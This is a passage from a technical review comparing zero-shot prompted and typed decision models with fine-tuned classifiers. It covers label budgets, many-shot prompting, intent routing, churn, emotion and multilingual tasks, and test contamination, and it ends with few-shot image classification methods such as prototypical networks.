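The bank could instead give Jev all 150 intents, which this experiment did not test. Iqbal and colleagues expect zero-shot systems to do worse with the full list, so a trained classifier would need fewer labels to overtake them. But a classifier trained on few labels also benefits from a short list, so at small budgets the effect could go either way. The lists also don't cover messages that fit no intent, so the crossover budgets don't account for them.

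### Personal data and business tables

The number of labels needed varies about as much on other kinds of data. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tests a model that, without any task labels, finds personal data in text. A fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, overtook it with 100 labelled examples in French, German and Spanish. In German, the fine-tuned model's F1 was 0.828 against 0.601. It needed about 500 labels on artificial English text and about 1,000 on artificial medical text, where the margin was only 0.009. The fine-tuned model had an easier job, since it only marked text as personal or not, without naming the type.

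Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, used 18 business tables, with tasks such as predicting which customers will leave or what a house will sell for. In a graduate course, 126 students each ran two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, on three of the tables. Each model got four kinds of prompt: two ways of writing out a row, each with no solved examples or with five. For the trained side Ding fitted a curve to each model's error:

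error(*N*) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *N* is the number of labels, *c* is the error that no amount of data removes, and *b* determines how fast the rest shrinks. A zero-shot model's error doesn't depend on *N*, so the crossover is the point where the trained model's error drops below it.

Ding compared each trained model with the best of the eight combinations of language model and prompt, chosen after the results were known. The trained model still won with the labels already available in 86% of the 70 pairs of table and trained model, and in 40% it won with the smallest training set tested. Gradient boosting, the usual choice for tables, won on every table but one, which was synthetic. Nano and mini are cheap language models, so a trained model would need more labels to overtake a stronger one, though Ding's margin is wide.

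In the same data, redrawing the 100 test rows of a classification table typically shifted the language model's error by 0.05, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When Ding rescored the best combinations on up to 2,500 rows, the share of pairs won by the trained model rose to 94%.

The model that learns from labels can itself be pretrained. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 Plus, a model pretrained for tables, with five zero-shot language models. Given 16 labelled rows, TabPFN-3 Plus had a 0.753 probability of ranking a random positive row above a random negative one, compared with 0.714 for the best language model. The paper calls these results comparable, but 16 labels were enough for TabPFN-3 Plus to overtake all five.

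### Putting the same labels into the prompt

A company with a few hundred labels could also put them all in the prompt instead of training a model, now that prompts can be long enough. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, tested this on Banking77 with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose as they added examples and levelled off at 50 to 70 per intent, or 3,850 to 5,390 labelled messages in every request. Shuffling the examples changed accuracy by 2 to 3%. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did better with few examples but got worse with the longest prompts.

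Their best result from choosing examples used only the 77 in the data set most similar to each new message. This shortens the prompt a lot but doesn't save any labelling, because someone has to label the whole pool before the search can work.

Performance levels off much sooner on tasks with fewer classes. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tests models on detecting illicit promotions, 16 to 32 examples were about enough for a yes-or-no decision, while performance at sorting the promotions into types kept improving with more.

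Examples in a prompt are worth less than the same examples used for training, at least once there are more than a few dozen. The cleanest evidence comes from Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models the same examples for 23 reasoning and language tasks, either as prompt examples or for fine-tuning. They also tried a combination: fine-tune the model on prompts that contain examples, then keep putting examples in the prompt when using it. These are the average accuracies:

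| Method | 30 examples, 2B model | 30 examples, 27B model | About 150 examples, 2B model | About 150 examples, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.2% | 64.6% | 37.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 27.3% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 72.6% |
| Both | 55.3% | 72.3% | 67.5% | 81.8% |

Prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning with 30 examples, but adding another 120 did not improve it. Fine-tuning gained 10 points from the added examples on the large model and 23 on the small one. Combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy in every comparison, and Bornschein and colleagues estimate that it needs a third to a tenth as many examples as the other methods to reach the same accuracy. The combination also beat the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reached 76.6% when prompted with the full set of examples. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may use long prompts better.

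Ding's tables show the same flattening. Going from no examples to five cut the median error by 0.062, but the error barely changed between 1 and 20 examples. The fitted exponent *b* was 0.019, against about 0.5 for training. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the part of the error that data can remove if the exponent is 0.5, but reduces it by less than 3% if the exponent is 0.019. Most of these fits were poor, so the exact exponent means little, but adding examples clearly helped little. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), a random forest's score on a table called splice rose from 0.46 with 8 examples to 0.91 with 512, while a Qwen language model with the same examples in its prompt went from 0.41 to 0.49.

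Older comparisons disagree about whether fine-tuning or in-context learning works better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute this to experiments that used models of different sizes, gave the methods unequal numbers of examples, or stopped fine-tuning after a single pass. They removed these differences by teaching 18 open models artificial languages from 1 to 1,024 sample strings. Fine-tuning was generally better at recognising new strings from the same language, and the two methods tied on related languages. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, finding that models learned well from a few examples but struggled with many.

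In *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o mini, a hosted model, on about 150 graded answers raised its F1 at marking short exam answers from 0.68 to 0.73.

### Fine-tuning on a handful per class

SetFit is a fine-tuning method for very small numbers of labels. It starts from a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. It trains the encoder on pairs of labelled messages, making the lists more similar when the messages share an intent and less similar when they don't. It then fits a simple classifier on the lists. Pairing produces many training examples from few labels. For example, 8 messages for each of 77 intents make 616 messages, which form 189,420 pairs.

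Training SetFit takes a modest amount of time. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), it took 87 seconds for 8 classes and 86 minutes for Banking77 with 16 examples per intent. With eight examples per class, one common class in the paper's own benchmark reached only 57.4% accuracy, though most classes improved when the number of examples doubled.

Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, compared SetFit, a LoRA adapter and in-context learning on Banking77, CLINC150, TREC and AG News. Their relative performance depended on the number of examples per class. Qu regards ten or fewer per class as a realistic budget, and ten for each of Banking77's 77 intents comes to 770 labels.

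But 770 is only the number of labels used for training. Experiments like Qu's draw the same number of examples from each class, which a bank can't do with unlabelled messages. If one message in a hundred reports a stolen card, the bank would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen messages to find ten that do.

### Labels outside the budget

Someone also has to choose the prompt wording, the learning rate and the number of training passes, and most researchers make these choices using extra labelled data, called a development set. Iqbal and colleagues' main experiment used development sets of 498 to 2,994 labels, so a "100-label" DeBERTa on CLINC150 relied on 3,094 labels in total.

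In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho measured how much such extra labels had helped prompted models. They tested nine models, from a small GPT-2 to GPT-3, with five solved examples of a factual question and up to 16 possible wordings. Choosing the wording with only those five examples was slightly better than picking one at random, and 5 to 7 points worse than choosing it on a large labelled set. For most of the models, the chosen wording beat the average one only about 56% of the time. ADAPET, a leading few-shot fine-tuning method at the time, also lost 2 to 10% when its settings were chosen using only the few-shot examples.

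Perez and colleagues concluded that a few-shot method tuned on a development set should be compared with a supervised model trained on all the labels the method used, including those in the development set. The earlier *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) had already limited its development set to the size of the training set, because a larger one gave a significant advantage.

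Current models follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, but their results still depend on the prompt. In Iqbal and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-4B scored 9.6 points higher on financial news with a plainer prompt format. Finding out which format is better requires labeled examples to test on.

Every method, including zero-shot, also needs labels for testing. If a router is right 90% of the time, the 95% margin of error on its measured accuracy is about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*) for *n* test messages. That is about 6 percentage points either way with 100 messages and about 2 with 1,000.

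Comparing two routers on the same messages is a little easier, because only the messages that exactly one router gets right affect the measured difference. If those are 10% of messages, the margin of error for a small difference is about 1.96 × √(0.1 / *n*), where *n* is the number of test messages. Detecting a one-point gap then takes around 3,800 test labels, more than most of the crossover budgets in this section.

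So if the bank labels 1,000 messages to check Jev, it can also train a competing model on them at no extra labelling cost. It trains on 800, tests on the other 200, and repeats this with a different 200 until every message has been tested once. Bornschein and colleagues use a variant that needs less compute, in which the model predicts each new example before training on it, and they choose the settings by the running score. On hate speech or financial news, 800 labels would be enough for DeBERTa to pass Jev. On CLINC150, Jev would still be ahead.

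Rare classes need the most labels. If 1% of messages report a stolen card, the bank has to label about 3,000 random messages to find 30 reports. With 30 reports and a true recall of 80%, the margin of error on the measured recall is still about plus or minus 14 points. The bank could find reports faster by searching for words like "stolen", but then its test set would contain mostly easy reports, and the measured recall would be too high.

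## Comparisons with fully trained classifiers on text

A company with thousands of labelled messages has more than the crossover budget for most tasks, so a classifier trained on all of them should beat a zero-shot model. In studies from 2025 and 2026 it usually does, but the margin ranges from almost 50 points on European Union legal documents in Maltese to nothing on a list of 150 intents, and the zero-shot model wins on a few tasks.

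### Two lists of intents and three stress tests

In August 2026, Rodrigues and Vas tested the same systems on two very different lists of intents. They trained a RoBERTa model, a logistic regression over word counts, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a message the intent of the most similar labelled messages. They compared these with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, prompted with only the list of intents.

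On ATIS, RoBERTa trained on 4,978 airline queries and got 95.9% of the 893 test queries right, while Claude got 84.1%. The gap is 11.8 points, or about 105 queries, with a 95% interval of 9.2 to 14.4 points. The word-count model also beat Claude, by 11 points. Part of the gap comes from the combined intents mentioned earlier, such as a flight question that also asks about the fare. RoBERTa can learn these from the labels, but Claude has to guess them.

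On CLINC150, where RoBERTa had 15,250 training messages, the two tied because RoBERTa's lead on ordinary requests (96.0% against 89.2%) offset Claude's lead on out-of-scope ones (85.6% against 58.1%). The tie therefore depends on the make-up of the test set, in which 1,000 of the 5,500 messages, or 18%, fit no intent. If those four rates stay the same, overall accuracy changes with the share of out-of-scope messages like this:

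| Share of out-of-scope messages | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 89.0% |
| 18% (the test set) | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| 40% | 80.8% | 87.8% |

The lines cross at about 20%. A bank whose customers nearly always ask about banking would lose at least five points by choosing Claude, but a bank with an open chat window on its home page might gain.

Claude has better recall, but it also rejects more ordinary requests as out of scope, about 158 of 4,500 compared with about 11 for RoBERTa, based on the published F1 scores. RoBERTa assigns many out-of-scope messages to an intent because it learns the out-of-scope class from examples, which cannot cover everything a customer might type.

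The second stress test is the new app described earlier, on which RoBERTa scored 0% and Claude about 94%. Rodrigues and Vas note that real apps may share some intents, which would make the result less extreme. Claude's score is more surprising, because it is about five points higher than its accuracy on ordinary requests with all 150 intents as options. The new app's shorter list of intents makes the task easier for a prompted model too.

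A company with a few labelled examples for a new app could try a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training. With five examples per intent, one such classifier scored 64.2% on CLINC150 and 28.1% on ATIS, where always guessing "flight" scores about 71%.

For the third test, a synthetic voice read out 120 CLINC150 requests. Rodrigues and Vas added white noise at four levels and transcribed the recordings with Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. At the worst level, the transcripts had an average word error rate of 28.9%. Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean speech to 92.5%, and the word-count model's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. Rodrigues and Vas did not run RoBERTa on the noisy transcripts. A word-count model is especially vulnerable to transcription errors, since a misheard word is often one it has never seen. Claude's lead also grew by only eight messages out of 120, from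 seven to fifteen. The test is decent evidence that Claude copes with bad transcripts, but it doesn't show whether Claude copes better than a fine-tuned encoder.

In the earlier figures, RoBERTa is also much faster and cheaper per message. A bank with a stable list of intents and plenty of labeled messages therefore has little reason to switch to Claude. Claude makes more sense when the list changes or messages are unusual.

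### Attack types in a terrorism database

A larger training set makes the advantage of training easier to see. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) used the Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland record of more than 200,000 incidents, each assigned to one of nine attack types. Meher trained on 170,623 incidents from before 2017 and tested on later ones, which matches the task of a researcher coding new events.

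The comparison included three fine-tuned models. ConfliBERT started from a model pretrained on texts about armed conflict, Confli-mBERT from a general encoder called ModernBERT, and ConflLlama from an 8-billion-weight language model. On a sample of 2,000 test events, ConfliBERT scored 79.7%, Confli-mBERT 75.8% and ConflLlama 72.9%. Of the three commercial models that Meher prompted without fine-tuning, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best with 65.9%, seven points below ConflLlama. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 56.5%. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 52%.

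The F1 scores for each attack type give a more mixed picture:

| Attack type | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | ConflLlama | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Assassination | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Attack on a facility | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
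| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Barricade with hostages | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Gemini matches the trained models on bombings but does very poorly on "Unknown", the type that coders assign when they cannot settle on another. About 11% of the test events carry that label, and ConfliBERT finds a little over half of them on the full test set. These events account for about six of the fourteen points between ConfliBERT and Gemini. Without "Unknown", Gemini would rank second, with an average F1 of 0.67 over the other eight types, compared with 0.72 for ConfliBERT, 0.62 for ConflLlama and 0.58 for Confli-mBERT.

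Gemini's lead on hijackings may not hold up, because the sample has only eight of them. But it fits a pattern in the fine-tuned models, which did worst on the types with the fewest training examples. Confli-mBERT was trained on 170,623 incidents, of which only 613 were hijackings, and Meher had already weighted each hijacking about 136 times as heavily as a bombing.

Two features of the prompt complicate the comparison. Meher calls it zero-shot, but the version in the paper's appendix contains five solved examples, none of them an "Unknown". It also requires the probabilities of the nine types to add up to 1, although one event can have several types. The last solved example gives three types probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. For Confli-mBERT, Meher counted a type as predicted when its probability passed 0.5. If the same cutoff applied to the prompted models, an answer like that would count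 as predicting no type. A scoring rule suited to the prompt might have narrowed the gap, though it would not have fixed the poor results on "Unknown".

Meher estimates that fine-tuning costs $5 to $15 in computing time, compared with about $10 to run Gemini once over the 37,709 test events. The fine-tuning estimate excludes the cost of producing the 170,623 labels, which already existed from decades of human coding.

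### Languages with less text to learn from

Prompted models are trained mostly on English text. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can still compete in Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. It compares nine prompted models with encoders that earlier projects had fine-tuned for each task, using 14 test sets, three of them in English.

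Whether prompting or fine-tuning did better depended on the task. For the sentiment of parliamentary speeches (three classes), most of the prompted models matched or beat an encoder fine-tuned on 13,000 hand-labelled sentences. For the genre of web pages (eight classes) and the topic of news articles and speeches (17 and 22 classes), the fine-tuned encoders beat most of the prompted models. The average rank over all 14 test sets was 2.3 for GPT-5, 2.4 for GPT-4o, 3.2 for the fine-tuned encoders and 3.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ranks don't show how large the gaps are, and some of the test sets are small. The genre sets in the South Slavic languages have 80 texts each, so one text can change a score by more than a point. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues had also removed many ambiguous texts from these sets, which probably helped the fine-tuned encoder.

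Prompted models scored only 2 to 7 points lower in the South Slavic languages than in English when classifying sentiment, and 3 to 10 points lower when classifying speeches by topic.

In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) tested 55 open models of up to 15 billion weights on Maltese, a harder case, using English instructions and either no example or one. They compared these models with several fine-tuned encoders, including BERTu, a small model pretrained only on Maltese. The prompted columns in the table below give the best score among the 55 models on each task. The best model was picked after the results were known, which biases these scores upward. All scores are macro-F1.

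| Task | Training labels | BERTu, fine-tuned | Best zero-shot | Best one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 595 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| News topic | 701 | 84.9 | 60.9 | 74.3 |
| Topic of a Bible verse | 860 | 77.5 | 34.2 | 31.9 |
| News categories, several per article | 10,784 | 58.3 | 36.1 | 25.9 |
| Topics of EU legal documents | 17,521 | 67.1 | 18.5 | 16.4 |

BERTu beat the prompted models on the first three tasks with fewer than 900 training labels for each. On the last two, Micallef and Borg gave the scoring program the number of labels each text should have, which helped the prompted models, but they still scored far below BERTu. The sentiment row deserves the least weight because another fine-tuned model, mT5, scored a perfect 100 on it. Micallef and Borg could not explain that score, and a perfect score on real text usually means that something in the data reveals the answer.

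The prompted models' performance depended mostly on whether their training data included Maltese, and less on their size. All 55 are open models from 2024 or earlier. The study tested no commercial model on these five tasks, and a current one might do much better.

### Four emotions, five languages

By late 2026 some zero-shot systems were much stronger. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) classified social media posts from ten data sets in five languages as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Their best zero-shot systems were GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI language model, and two typed decision models, Jev and OpenAI Decisions, the second of which runs on GPT-6 Luna. For comparison, they fine-tuned two multilingual emotion encoders on each data set's training split, three times each.

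On average, the three zero-shot systems scored about one macro-F1 point below the encoder fine-tuned on the same data set. Piccolo and colleagues had decided that a gap under two points would not matter in practice, but their test sets were too small to rule out a gap of four or five points. On single data sets, the gap was as large as 22 points in either direction. The fine-tuned encoder won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts and the largest of the ten data sets.

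When tested on a different data set from the one they were trained on, the encoders lost to the zero-shot systems by 8 to 15 points, even though the data sets used the same names for the four emotions. This is the relevant comparison for a company without its own labels, because its alternative to prompting is usually a classifier that someone else trained on other people's posts. The best emotion model available to download and use without further training also lost, by about 6 points.

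The task was easier than real emotion detection because Piccolo and colleagues removed 5,237 texts that carried more than one of the four emotions, and dropped neutral texts and the emotions disgust and surprise.

### Customers who want to leave

Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, tested the widest range of recent systems. On 19 November 2026 they sent 317 rows of data to 16 typed decision models from different vendors and seven prompted language models, and they trained two classifiers on the same rows. Each row pairs a short chatbot message with a brand, mostly a Swiss phone company, and the question is whether the message shows that the customer wants to leave that brand. A selection of their results:

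| System | Kind | F1 | Accuracy on brand-dependent rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider V1.3 (Perplexity) | typed decision model | 0.95 | 98% |
| Jev 1.14 | typed decision model | 0.94 | 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | prompted | 0.94 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | prompted | 0.90 | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | prompted | 0.89 | 96% |
| Mammoth-1 | typed decision model | 0.87 | 77% |
| Kev-4B | typed decision model | 0.73 | 62% |
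| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | trained | 0.65 | 51% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | trained | 0.62 | 60% |

The last column covers 81 rows in which the same message has different labels for different brands. "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" is bad news for Swisscom and good news for Salt. Both trained classifiers were close to guessing on these rows, and the word-count model was limited by its structure. Apart from a small rescaling for message length, it adds a number for the words of the message to a number for the brand. To label that message correctly for both companies, it has to give Swisscom the higher brand number. To label "I want to switch from Salt to Swisscom" correctly for both, it has to give Salt the higher one. No choice of weights does both, so more labeled examples would not help. A fine-tuned encoder does not have this limit because it processes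 the brand and the message together.

Weisser and Lukassen compared against weak trained classifiers. Both were logistic regressions, each trained on about 250 rows at a time. They report that a neural network from 2018 reached an F1 of 82 to 84 on the same corpus after training only on social media posts. They also cite a comparison on recorded calls to a telecom provider, where GPT-4 without training scored 0.95 and the provider's own fine-tuned classifier scored 0.91, on a test set with 28 churn cases. Their churn study suggests that the best zero-shot systems are very good at this task and that a company with 300 labels should not expect logistic regression to match them. It remains unclear whether these systems beat a classifier trained on several thousand labels.

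The study is more useful for comparing zero-shot systems with each other. Typed decision models ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, so the choice of vendor mattered more than the choice between a typed model and a prompted one. Jev took 0.26 seconds per decision and cost $0.019 per thousand decisions, against 1.5 seconds and $0.68 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Weisser and Lukassen set both GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the lowest effort, so neither used any reasoning before answering. These two are still the closest models in any of these studies to the strongest of late 2026.

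### When a label's ordinary meaning is enough

Differences in what the two kinds of model learn about labels could explain many of these results. A prompted model has learned the ordinary meanings of words, so it should do well when a label's ordinary meaning is enough to classify the text. A trained classifier also learns how the annotators used the label, so it should do better when the answer depends on a codebook (the written rules that annotators follow) or on local habits.

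The terrorism data fit this explanation. Anyone who reads English can recognise a bombing, but the database's coders had their own practice for using "Unknown". Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues explain their results the same way, since sentiment is a broad everyday notion and their genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines. The emotion study also supports the explanation, because an encoder trained on one data set did much worse on the next, which should not happen if "anger" meant the same thing to every team of annotators. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), cited by Weisser and Lukassen, reviewed 24 published papers and found that typed decision models fail most often when a task depends on a rule that the label's name does not state.

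Plain label names do not always let a zero-shot model match a trained classifier. The intents in CLINC150 have plain names, but RoBERTa still beat Claude by almost seven points on ordinary requests, likely because the 150 intents overlap and a message can reasonably fit two or three of them. Maltese news topics also have plain names, but BERTu beat the best zero-shot model on them by 24 points, because familiar labels such as "sport" do not help a model that reads Maltese badly.

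The South Slavic topic classifiers are a stranger exception because no human labelled their training data. The one for parliamentary speeches learned from about 30,000 speeches that GPT-4o had labelled without any examples, and the one for news also learned from a language model's labels. They cannot have picked up a convention from human annotators, but they still beat most of the prompted models. They learned one strong model's reading of the topic definitions, while the weaker models they beat had only the definitions.

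The churn study is a counterexample. Whether a message counts as churn there depends on a local rule about which company is asking, and the zero-shot systems got nearly all of those cases right. They could do so because the prompt included the rule that moving to the brand is not churn and that the same wording can be churn for one brand and not for another.

A local convention is a problem for a prompted model only if nobody has written it down or the model cannot apply what is written. The bank could state in its prompt that a transfer counts as delayed for the first two working days and as failed after that, and a good model would probably follow the rule. Staff would find it much harder to write down a habit they have never noticed. One sentence of instruction is also sometimes not enough. Meher's prompt told the models to use "Unknown" for vague descriptions, but Gemini's F1 was still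 0.07.

A request to a typed decision model names each option and can also define it. According to *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026), a model may choose an option because of its name, even when the definition contradicts that choice. Format checks can't catch this mistake because the chosen option is still valid. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* gives the example of a company that wants to escalate a message when a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for a refund. The company puts this rule in the definition and treats the name as a tag for reading the answer back, but the models tested tend to follow the name. One model in the study, VON, avoided the problem because its input never includes the name. A bank that uses "complaint" in a narrower sense than its customers do should therefore rename the option, which costs nothing, before paying for labelled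 examples.

Training a language model to make typed decisions can also make it worse at applying such rules. Mammoth-1 is Qwen3.5-27B with extra training for decisions. On the brand-dependent churn messages, Mammoth-1 was right 77% of the time and the original Qwen 96%. All five typed models that Weisser and Lukassen could compare with their originals did worse on these messages, though three of the differences were within the margin of error.

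### Test sets the models may have seen

Researchers call a test set contaminated if its contents appeared in the model's pretraining data. A model trained on the test messages and their labels can partly recall the answers. ATIS dates from 1990, the churn corpus from 2018 and CLINC150 from 2019, and all three are public. Weisser and Lukassen say that contamination may partly explain the very high scores in the churn study. Micallef and Borg add that some developers deliberately include public tasks in the later stages of training to teach the model to follow instructions.

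Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues kept most of their test sets off the internet for this reason. Only the sentiment sets were public, and the prompted models did best on sentiment. Contamination could explain that result, but so could the number of classes, since sentiment had the fewest. Pecher and colleagues found that prompted models did much better on data sets that had been part of the models' pretraining.

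Contamination makes prompted models look better than they are, so their losses are more trustworthy than their ties. ATIS could easily have been in Claude's pretraining data, yet Claude still lost by 11.8 points. Its tie on CLINC150 might become a loss on a bank's private messages. There is one result of this kind on private data, though it concerns records rather than messages. In *VRLLM* (2026), large commercial models scored 10,000 of a company's own transactions without training. Newer generations did better, but none of the models detected any target cases within the company's required limit on false alarms.

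### Cheap models, weak rivals and plain prompts

Other weaknesses in these comparisons put the prompted models at a disadvantage. Rodrigues and Vas tested one small model, and Meher's commercial models were all from the cheaper tiers. On churn, GPT-6.2 Sol beat the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna by four points, so a stronger model might have closed part of the gap on ATIS or on attack types. However, GPT-5 was no better than the older GPT-4o on some of the South Slavic test sets.

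Weak trained classifiers distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Examples include the logistic regressions in the churn study and the word-count model in the speech test. Rodrigues and Vas also reported that they at first found a large advantage for Claude on ATIS, when the trained classifier had learned from only 56 queries. The advantage disappeared once they trained it on all 4,978. The size of the training set is the first thing worth checking in any claim that a prompted model beats a trained one.

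Most of these studies also used one untuned prompt for every model. Piccolo and colleagues tested four wordings of the question. The scores of the three best zero-shot systems typically moved by about one point, while those of Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, were clearly unstable. Giving the instructions in the language of each post instead of Italian changed the best systems' results by less than a point.

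If wording changes a strong model's score by only about a point, rephrasing the prompt is unlikely to recover 12 points on ATIS. Adding information to the prompt might recover more, for example by explaining which combinations of intents the annotators allowed or by including a few solved queries that show them. Rodrigues and Vas expect examples to narrow the gap, but note that someone would have to label them.

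## Comparisons on images and object detection

A factory that wants a camera to spot scratched parts can label several thousand pictures, or start from a pretrained model and label few or none. Zero-shot models now come close to supervised ones on photographs of everyday things, but remain far behind on the unusual pictures that factories and clinics produce. Much of this gap does not show up in the older few-shot tests.

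### Five new classes, a few pictures of each

An N-way K-shot test measures how well a method learns new classes. The researcher draws N classes that were absent from the model's training and gives the method K labelled pictures of each, called the support set. The method then assigns each picture in a second set, the query set, to one of the N classes. Researchers call each draw an episode and report the average accuracy over hundreds of episodes.

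Image comparisons usually use miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 small photographs each, taken from the much larger ImageNet collection. Researchers train each method on 64 classes, use another 16 to choose its settings, and hold back the remaining 20 for the test. In a 5-way 5-shot episode, a method gets 25 labelled pictures, five from each of five classes, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

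Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed a simple method for this test:

1. Embed: a neural network turns each support picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Average: for each class, the method averages the embeddings of its K pictures. The result is the class's prototype.
3. Assign: the method embeds the query picture, measures its squared distance to every prototype, and picks the nearest. The probability of a class is exp(−distance) divided by the sum of exp(−distance) over all the classes.

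Here is a made-up 3-way 2-shot case with embeddings of only two numbers, where the query picture lands at (2, 2):

| Class | Support embeddings | Prototype | Squared distance to query | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | (0, 2) and (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Dent | (3, 0) and (3, 2) | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.27 |
| Scratch | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 8 | under 0.001 |

The new pictures only determine a few averages, so the method can hardly overfit them. All the learning happens earlier, on episodes drawn from the 64 training classes, which train the network to place query pictures nearer to the right prototype. Snell and colleagues found that training worked better with more classes per episode than in the test, 20 or 30 instead of five. Their method reached 49.4% accuracy with one picture per class and 68.2% with five, compared with 28.9% and 49.8% for a nearest-neighbour method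 that used the features of an ordinary classifier.

### Plain pretraining with a new last layer

More elaborate methods followed. Most were forms of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared four of these methods with a simple baseline in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*. The baseline trains an ordinary classifier on all the training classes, freezes the network, and fits a new last layer to the few labelled pictures.

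Earlier papers had understated this baseline's accuracy. When Chen and colleagues added standard random cropping, flipping and recolouring of the training images, its 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 54.5% to 62.5%, compared with 64.2% for prototypical networks trained under the same conditions. With deeper networks, it outperformed some of the meta-learning methods.

They also trained on miniImageNet and tested on 50 bird species from a different collection. This is closer to a company's position, since its pictures rarely resemble the ones used in pretraining. The 5-shot accuracies with an 18-layer network were:

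| Method | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 65.6% |
| Prototypical networks | 62.0% |
| RelationNet | 57.7% |
| MatchingNet | 53.1% |
| MAML | 51.3% |

A year later, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained a network to classify all the training classes at once, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression to its features for each episode. This scored 62.0% with one picture per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, the strongest meta-learning method with the same 12-layer network design, tied it at one shot (62.6%) and scored slightly lower at five (78.6%). On a larger test set, tieredImageNet, the simple method led by almost four points at one shot and three at five.

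The simple method is the two-stage learner from the theory section, with a fixed representation and a small final rule. Its success suggests that most of the progress on these tests came from better representations. This is convenient for companies, which can download a good pretrained network and fit a logistic regression in seconds.

### What balanced, closed tests leave out

In the miniImageNet test, there are only five classes to choose from, every query picture belongs to one of them, and all five are equally common. An accuracy of 80% on this test therefore does not mean that a factory could label five pictures of each defect and classify 80% of its parts correctly.

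Classification gets harder as the number of classes grows. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the one-shot error of prototypical networks rose from 1.2% with five classes to 4.0% with twenty.

Unequal class frequencies are a bigger problem. If a classifier gets 80% of scratched parts and 80% of sound parts right, then 80% of the parts it flags in a balanced test are scratched. On a production line where only one part in 100 is scratched, the same classifier would flag 8 of the 10 scratched parts and 198 of the 990 sound ones in a batch of 1,000, so fewer than 4% of the flagged parts would be scratched.

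The narrow confidence intervals in these papers can also mislead. The 49.4% for prototypical networks has a margin of 0.8 points, but it is an average over 600 episodes, and that margin implies a standard deviation of about 10 points between single episodes. Some of that spread comes from the changing classes and the small query sets, but a factory that labels one picture of each defect still gets an accuracy that depends on that one set of pictures. The new classes also usually come from the same collection as the training classes, which Chen and colleagues call unrealistic.

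### When known classes compete with new ones

Before 2021, most zero-shot image methods trained a model on labelled pictures of some classes, called the seen classes, and on a list of attributes for every class, such as "has stripes" or "lives in water". The model then had to recognise unseen classes from their attributes alone. The standard test was closed, meaning it offered only the unseen classes as options. Generalized zero-shot testing offers all the classes, seen and unseen, and includes pictures of both.

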